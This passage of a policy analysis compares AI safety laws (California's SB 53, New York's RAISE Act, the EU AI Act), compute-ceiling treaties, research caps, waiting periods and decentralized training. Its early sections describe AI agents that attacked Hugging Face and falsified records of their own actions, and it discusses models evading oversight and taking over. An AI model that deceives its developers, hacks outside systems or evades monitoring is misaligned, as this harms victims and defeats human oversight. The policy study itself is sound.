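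Smaller frontier developers have much lighter duties. When they release a new model, they must publish a report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but the report need not cover how dangerous the model is. They must also report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a small company that kept an incident secret would break the law without risking a fine under it.

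Developers must report only very serious incidents. The law covers catastrophic harm, and death or injury that results from losing control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its parameters. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

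The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of these definitions. It killed and injured nobody, so only the rule on deception could plausibly apply. Some agents falsified records of their own actions during a hacking test that was not designed to elicit deception, so a regulator could argue that OpenAI had to report the incident. OpenAI could answer that small falsifications by agents trying to pass a test did not materially raise the risk of a disaster with more than 50 victims. The duty would also depend on whether training the prototype had used more than 10^26 FLOP. A law meant to warn officials about loss of control should clearly cover such a case.

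SB 53 covers some risks that arise before a model is released. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model, and a developer's framework must address models that evade oversight during internal use. This fits the argument that a system could become dangerous before release. But these duties depend on the compute threshold, so a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not covered, even if it is the most capable model in the world. Anthropic may publish the same information about it voluntarily.

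*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's protections against retaliation mainly cover whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer who found a problem while doing other work would have to use California's general whistleblower law. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

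The public will learn little from the incident reports because the law exempts them from disclosure, but the state must publish anonymous, combined summaries every year from January 2027. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Changing the definition would take a new law, though an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust it.

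### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The state could have gone to court to enforce that rule, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

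The original act also addressed two of the problems with compute thresholds. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the training cost more than $5 million, however few operations it took. It would also have required developers to report a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. That requirement would have fitted the Hugging Face attack better than anything in SB 53.

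Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended act in March 2026. It copies most of California's definitions and duties, and drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the rule on distilled models.

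New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps or adds some stricter terms. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It exempts universities in the state when they do academic research. A large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the regulator's costs, before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement every two years.

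The filing requirement resembles a licence, but the statement identifies the company and doesn't have to show that the model is safe. Davis Polk, a law firm, puts the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. The daily penalty comes to at most $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The filings could still be valuable, because for the first time a state would have an official list of the large developers working above the threshold. New York's financial regulator can also write detailed rules, which could make the law stricter or milder than its text suggests.

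The rewrite of New York's RAISE Act removed the requirement that a run cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This makes little difference today, because a run at the compute threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $170 million at DeepSeek's prices. But as chips get cheaper, the cost requirement would have exempted more and more runs above that threshold.

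### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold for serious duties and by far the largest fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties also apply to open-weight models.

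The European threshold is more flexible than the American ones. A developer can try to show that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament. A record-setting model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore come under the European rules.

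Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

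Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or $1.9 million at DeepSeek's prices, so ordinary fine-tuning falls well below the threshold. A much cheaper modification could still remove a model's safety training, and the person who made it would have none of those duties.

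The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. These exemptions protect academic work, but they create a gap that SB 53 doesn't have. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it could argue that the prototype was research and that the Act never covered it.

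On the other side, the Commission's guidelines treat everything a company builds from one large pre-training run as a single model, so a prototype might count as part of a model the company already sells. The exemption for testing also excludes tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its test to be isolated, but the agents attacked a real company. The law does not clearly settle which of these facts should decide the matter.

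### How many models and companies are covered?

Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP in a list that runs to about mid-2025. The table adds Grok 4, which was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary. The figure for 10^23 comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 study and includes many models that are neither large by current standards nor well known.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Models estimated above it | Developers | Forecast |
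|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, general-purpose models | At least 324 | No count | None |
| 10^25 | EU, systemic risk | 34 | 12 | 103–306 models by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 | California and New York | 3 | 2 | About 30 models by the start of 2027, over 200 by 2030 |

The 12 developers with models above the European threshold include companies in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. The number of models above the threshold is certainly higher than 34, because companies have released many more since the list ended. Epoch also could not rule out that another 22 models exceeded the threshold at the time. Where Epoch estimated training compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to move several models across the threshold.

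The count above 10^26 is even less certain. It consists of Grok 3, Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4 is speculative, with a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch generally allows for a thirtyfold error in either direction in estimates it labels speculative. Since Kaplan says outsiders usually guess too high for Claude models, xAI is the only company that public evidence places firmly above California's threshold. OpenAI and Google may well have passed it too, but few companies have publicly disclosed doing so, according to the legal news service JD Supra.

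The forecasts for 2028 come from Kumar and Manning, and those for 10^26 come from Epoch. Epoch forecast about 10 to 80 models at the start of 2027. In its central case, it assumed that the largest runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, but no known run between July 2025 and September 2026 was larger than Grok 4's. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have stopped publishing figures. Either way, a law that relies on developers to recognise that they are covered needs some way to check that they do.

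### Congress and the White House

The federal government opposes both state laws. In December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump issued an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which Alston & Bird, another law firm, describes as a challenge to burdensome state AI laws. Davis Polk reports that the order directs officials to act against "the most onerous and excessive" state laws, possibly by suing the states. The order can't itself overturn a state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. California's law was still in force in July, when National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) described its duties.

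Congress has considered many replacements but passed none. Its members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

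House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Regular audits would be stricter than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But three years is a long time to suspend state laws in this field, because the computation needed for a given ability will fall about 200-fold in that time if it keeps falling sixfold a year.

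A draft Senate bill goes further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators want it to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. This would bring federal law close to licensing, though of model releases rather than training runs. The draft would also override state AI laws.

The Democrats' gains in November's midterm elections could make a federal standard and tougher oversight more likely, but Smith doesn't expect those gains to end the patchwork of state laws (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

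The Trump administration has relied on voluntary agreements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate their new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because Trump now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to do the same that day.

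Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord, but Microsoft and the Chinese developers did not. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned, during training as well as in use, and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor should check them again, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

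The outside audits make the accord stricter than SB 53 on paper, but it creates no legal duties, and a company that ignored it would face no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. It also cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. If that report is accurate, it is a good reason to doubt that internal controls are enough without outside enforcement.

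### The gap between the argument and the laws

The argument for restricting training runs concerns the death or permanent disempowerment of all humanity. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set their thresholds at more than 50 victims or more than $1 billion in damage, and neither mentions extinction. Anthropic's draft share prospectus does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report cited by Basu.

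The lower threshold let legislators act without settling how likely extinction is. Both state laws also list a model evading its developer's control as one route to catastrophe, so they cover early stages of the events that worry people like Scher and colleagues. The laws' passage shows that lawmakers take large accidents seriously, but not that they have accepted the case for a cap or a ban.

The laws also rely heavily on fines, which regulators could not impose after human extinction. Preventing extinction requires someone who can stop a dangerous run or keep a dangerous model out of use in time. The Commission can order a model off the European market, but that would not stop a system that had already escaped during training.

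When these rules address whether to stop developing a model, they usually leave the decision to the developer. SB 53 requires large companies to describe how they decide whether a model is safe enough, but it doesn't set a standard. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest any of these rules comes to limiting training, though each company defines what counts as acceptable.

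## How strict would limits have to be to prevent the danger?

No law in force limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, or how quickly AI may improve. Proposals for such limits range from a worldwide ban on training runs costing more than about $2 million to a two-week wait that one company has adopted on its own. They differ so much mainly because their proponents disagree about how long it would take to make advanced AI safe.

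### Yudkowsky's falling ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known demand for a strict limit in Time magazine in March 2023. He had declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter because he thought its demands were far too weak. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of AI chips, set a worldwide ceiling on the computation anyone could use to train a model, and lower it as training methods improved. The halt would be indefinite, with no exemptions for governments or armed forces.

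Yudkowsky named no starting figure, but it is easy to work out where a falling ceiling leads. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a ceiling that starts at 10^25 FLOP would have to fall within three years to

10^25 / 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP

just to hold capabilities where they are. At DeepSeek-V3's prices, a run of that size costs about $80,000. After six years the ceiling would be so low that a single H100 could reach it in about a week. A rule that at first stopped a dozen companies would end up applying to small laboratories and then to individuals. The alternative is to slow the improvement in methods, which means limiting research.

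### The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that combines a low ceiling on the size of training runs with limits on research. The table lists the treaty's training rules and what a run at each limit would cost at DeepSeek-V3's prices.

| Training run | Rule | Cost at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | $17,000 |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring | $1.7 million |
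| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | – |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden | $170,000 |

For a run in the monitored band, the developer would hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and estimate the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the treaty's technical body could pause the run.

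The treaty would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared and monitored site. Smaller groups could stay where they were, as long as nobody linked them together. Countries would ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The technical body could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing, even above the ceiling.

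The United States and China would form the governing council at first, and each would have a veto. Other states could join the council later, and the treaty's members would try to bring in every country. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The restrictions would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

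### Why the ceiling is below existing models

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3, which took three times that amount. People could keep using these models under the treaty, but new training runs would have to stay below a size that many companies had already exceeded.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting a low limit. Nobody knows how large a run has to be before the model becomes dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be fatal, whereas setting it too low would only forgo some benefits. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because once one existed, governments would have to control inference as well, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

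Scher and colleagues also wanted a margin for better training methods, and that margin has shrunk since they wrote. They assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching DeepSeek-V3 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP two years after its release. If the factor were six, it would take only 9 × 10^22 FLOP. In either case, a developer could now train a better model than DeepSeek-V3 without breaking the treaty. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and say the plan would work if governments adopted it soon but could fail if governments waited.

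Earlier treaties have set limits below what already existed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. These treaties went further in one respect than a limit on training runs would, because governments had to give up weapons they already owned. Inspectors could also count warships and warheads more easily than they could count training runs.

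The limit of 16 chips follows from the ceiling of 10^24 operations. At DeepSeek's efficiency, one H100 performs about 10^22 operations in a year, so an unmonitored group of 16 would need about six years to reach the ceiling, and someone would probably notice before then. But the group would need only about seven months to reach 10^23, the limit on further training of existing models. Anyone with half a million dollars could break that rule on hardware the treaty leaves unmonitored, perhaps by giving a powerful open-weight model extensive reinforcement learning.

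### How other proposals set the ceiling

Most plans for an international agreement set a much higher ceiling. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight of them for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory. Four name a compute threshold, and the other four leave it open because they are mainly about verification. The four with thresholds are Scher and colleagues' treaty, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute.

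The table's last column shows how many H100s could reach each ceiling in twelve months, at 10^22 operations per chip per year.

| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | H100s that could reach the ceiling in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 100 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | 1,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 |
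| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 |

The highest ceilings on training compute are a thousand times the lowest. Better methods would make up that difference in about four years if they improve sixfold each year, or in about six years if they improve threefold. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is twice the size of the largest known training run, so it would not have stopped any publicly known model.

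Aguirre's main target is AI that is highly intelligent, general and autonomous. Below his ceiling, he would rely on licences and on making developers legally liable for harm, with lighter rules for systems that lack one of those properties. This would leave most current AI alone. But developers could keep finding better methods and use them in runs of up to 10^27 FLOP, so someone who expects the next generation or two of models to be dangerous can't rely on the ceiling to prevent them.

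Both milder schemes also limit computing speed. Aguirre would forbid more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, and Miotti and colleagues would forbid more than 10^19. If these limits apply to a single linked cluster, they are stricter than the ceilings on total computation. A cluster at Miotti's speed limit would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations, so in practice its owner could not train a model with anywhere near that much computation. Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, which has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, would exceed both limits if it worked as one machine.

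Inspectors would have a much harder job under a lower ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can detect most sites with the power of at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Under the two lower ceilings, governments would therefore have to look for sites they might not be able to find.

### Caps on computing power for research

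In 2026, much of the debate moved from the size of individual runs to how fast AI companies improve their models. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published some of the most detailed plans. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published a week after AI company employees released their open letter on pacing, offered four options.

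The simplest limit is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. The second would require them to use at least 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving up to 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, so that auditors would not need to judge what counts as safety research. A company would have little reason to label other valuable research as safety work if its rivals could read it.

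Under the third option, companies could use AI to help with AI research only if the model had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The fourth would set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors enforce it. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best system if done well. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month. But a company that used its full allowance every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year, more than the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

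*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) develops a simpler version of the second option. Each company would log and classify every job on its chips, then publish the share that went into making AI more capable. An independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit that share. Capability research includes training, experiments, preparing data, and running AI agents that help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capability also counts.

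Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power on such research. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", a rapid feedback loop in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and say governments should use the year to agree on something more durable.

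A cap on the share of a company's computing power used for research gets weaker as the company buys more chips. Lowering that share from 64% to 15% cuts research computing power by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total computing power tripled every year, its researchers would be back to their original amount in 16 months. To stay effective, the cap would have to keep falling, or limit the amount of computing power instead of the share.

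### California's SB 27

On 8 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which includes both a cap and a waiting period. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From April 2027, these companies could use only a certain percentage of their computing power for that research. They would also have to wait a certain time after finishing a frontier model before using it to help build better ones. In the meantime, they could still test it, train it further, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work.

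The bill leaves both the percentage and the waiting time blank. It doesn't limit the size of a training run, so a company could train the largest model yet as long as it kept to its share. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could slow progress in other ways or require companies to use a minimum amount of computing power for safety. Fines could reach $1 million, or a percentage of worldwide revenue that is also left blank, per violation per day.

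Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and advised one of the groups sponsoring it, but they say it would gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". Their biggest worry is that both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with smaller models, and they think a new model below that threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that would be allowed after a wait of several months.

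Whether they are right depends on how large those older models are. With a sixfold yearly improvement, a new model just under 10^25 FLOP would match a nine-month-old model of about 3.8 × 10^25, but matching one of 10^26 would take 15 months of progress. Since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26, and some apparently much less, the exemption could remove most of the effect of a nine-month wait at Anthropic. It would be less useful to a company that relied on much larger models. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, but that would apply the rules on frontier research to small models, though only at the largest companies.

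Companies could get around the bill in other ways. A start-up could use a leading company's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results could reach that company. Each developer may also choose how it measures computing power, and independent checks of the companies' figures would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Some of the bill's supporters also doubt that an April 2027 cap would come early enough, because Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, sees an even chance that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027.

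### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive wants a milder slowdown. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had started to accelerate its own development and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked for outside evaluators with almost the same access as employees, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

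Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. Today's models are far more useful to study. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two to work on alignment before AI reaches critical abilities. But he says pacing AI development does not mean halting training.

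*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would set a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Finally, it would forbid companies to train or deploy a model above a set level of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Amodei, quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

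The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A government agency could lengthen this period substantially. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, which would leave room for a law like SB 27.

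Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also put off pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The company gives something up by taking these steps, but it can reverse any of them at any time.

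A legal waiting period would need a clear starting point, since developers produce many versions of a model during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (forum user annawang, 2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version's parameters. The wait would begin on the day the fingerprint was sent, and until it ended, staff could use that exact version only for safety testing. The required wait might be 10 days at first and rise to 90 as models developed problems that take longer to find. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime, because a ban on further training would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing.

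### How much time each measure would gain

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI research might speed up as AI systems do more of it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses it to estimate how long Amodei's measures would delay AI that can do the work of the best AI researchers, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

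| Measure | Estimated delay | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2–3 days to dangerous abilities (Lifland) | Other research carries on |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Company keeps to it as AI research speeds up |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones (Lifland); 126 days to superintelligence for a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Lifland: starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement |
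| 15% cap on research computing power | About a year to an intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) | Starts in January 2027 |
| SB 27 | A year or so (Lifland and colleagues) | Optimistic case, with the bill's main figures still blank |

A wait applied to each new generation of models delays superintelligence by more than the length of one wait, but the total delay is still small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Claude needs six more generations to become extremely capable. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the six waits would add up to 12 weeks.

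These figures are rough. Lifland says his are medians with a very wide range, and that the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pre-training delay. Lifland's agreement with Gould and Bostock isn't independent confirmation, because both analyses rely on the same project's work. If AI research speeds up less than the model predicts, a waiting period would make less difference, but it would also be less necessary.

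Even with a wide margin of error, the waiting period falls well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. His other principles could make up the difference. If an agency set strict capability thresholds, for example, companies might have to stop for years until their safety methods caught up. But nobody can estimate how much time this would gain until someone sets the thresholds and decides how much safety is enough. Lifland therefore prefers caps on computing power, because auditors can count chip-hours more easily than they can agree on whether a model is safe.

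### Amodei's case against a pause

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his view, the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and governments make, and could be very small if they choose well.

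Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slower progress. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but go only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

China limits what any purely American measure can achieve. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Amodei puts the usual American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months. Scher and colleagues estimate six months. The United States could slow down for somewhat longer than its lead suggests because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, Chinese companies learn partly by distilling or stealing American models and would have less to copy. Still, a slowdown that lasted many years would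 need China's agreement.

### How much delay would be enough?

The value of a delay depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20%, a one-year delay lowers it to 18% under Bostrom's assumption that it falls by a tenth each year, and to 10% under a more hopeful assumption that it halves each year.

| Delay | Risk if it falls by a tenth a year | Risk if it halves each year |
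|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 19.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 year | 18% | 10% |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| 28 years | 1.0% | Almost zero |

On the hopeful assumption, a few years of delay would remove most of the danger, which is roughly Amodei's view, but on the other it would take decades, as Scher and colleagues fear. A four-month delay wouldn't prevent the danger on either assumption, but it would lower the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points. That would save 57 million lives in expectation, before subtracting the people who would die while waiting for AI's medical benefits. Someone can therefore reasonably support a waiting period even if they think it is far too weak to rely on.

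A delay of decades is hard to achieve with rules that affect only a few companies. Suppose governments adopted the 10^24 ceiling and the 16-chip limit but allowed research to continue. An unmonitored group of 16 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^23 operations in a year. If methods improved sixfold a year, then after about one year of progress, a year-long run on those chips could match a model trained at the ceiling with today's methods. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, it would take 20 months of progress. A single H100 running for a year could do the same after 2.6 years of progress at the faster rate or 4.2 at the slower one.

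Governments would then have to track down individual chips, or control the research that makes small runs so powerful. Scher and colleagues chose to control research, though they say restricting it is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, which would keep the restriction fairly narrow. They worry about sudden breakthroughs as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, and another breakthrough like it could very quickly make the ceiling too high. An entirely different approach to AI might hardly need specialised chips.

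Someone can support a high ceiling if they believe that only enormous runs can be dangerous, or a short wait if they believe that safety research will soon succeed. Anyone who thinks neither is likely has to accept limits on research and small clusters, or accept that the danger will remain. Supporters of SB 27 do not have to choose yet. Lifland and colleagues see the bill as a way to gain time for an international agreement, and Scher and colleagues describe a version of their treaty that countries could introduce in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building. Waiting makes this strategy harder, though, because a low ceiling has to cover smaller machines each year as methods improve.

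## Can training spread over many sites be found and inspected?

A ceiling on training runs works only if inspectors can find the runs that exceed it. This looked fairly easy when a large run needed thousands of chips in one place, because a building that holds so many is hard to miss. Developers can now split a run among sites that exchange data over ordinary internet connections. Nobody is known to have trained a leading model this way, but volunteers have already completed a run with half the compute allowed by the strictest proposed ceiling, 10^24 FLOP.

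### Why training normally needs one cluster

In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the text. It then calculates gradients, the small adjustments to every parameter that would improve the model's predictions. Before the next step, all the groups average their gradients and update their copies in the same way. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, they do this several times a second.

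Training a model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters takes about 235,000 updates, and one set of gradients is about 2.7 terabytes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that exchanging the gradients over home connections with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years. Cables inside a data centre carry tens or hundreds of gigabytes per second.

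The chips also have to wait for one another, so one slow or broken chip delays all the rest. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, even though it ran in a purpose-built cluster. A conventional run would make hardly any progress on machines that strangers could switch off at any moment.

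### Training with rare exchanges

In 2023, researchers published a method called DiLoCo that needs far fewer exchanges. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains alone for up to 500 steps. It then sends the others the change in its parameters, the sites combine their changes, and they all continue from the updated model. This cuts the traffic 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse. Sites can cut traffic further by rounding the numbers they send, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later.

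The copies of the model diverge while they are trained separately, and training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI estimates that a run on eight sites needs 1.5 times as much computation as a run on one site to get the same result. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives six times as much.

Google's newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also removes the waiting. Each part of the system trains without stopping, while a central program merges pieces of the model from whichever parts are ready. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a conventional run spent 40% of its chip time on useful work, compared with 86% for a run in 16 independent parts. In real but much smaller experiments, the models did about as well as conventionally trained ones. Google wants to keep training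 when hardware fails, not to avoid inspectors, so a treaty that restricted research on distributed training would also stop work that companies want for their own data centres.

### Companies that link their own data centres

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that connect their own clusters from communities that train a model together over the internet. The two pose different problems for a regulator.

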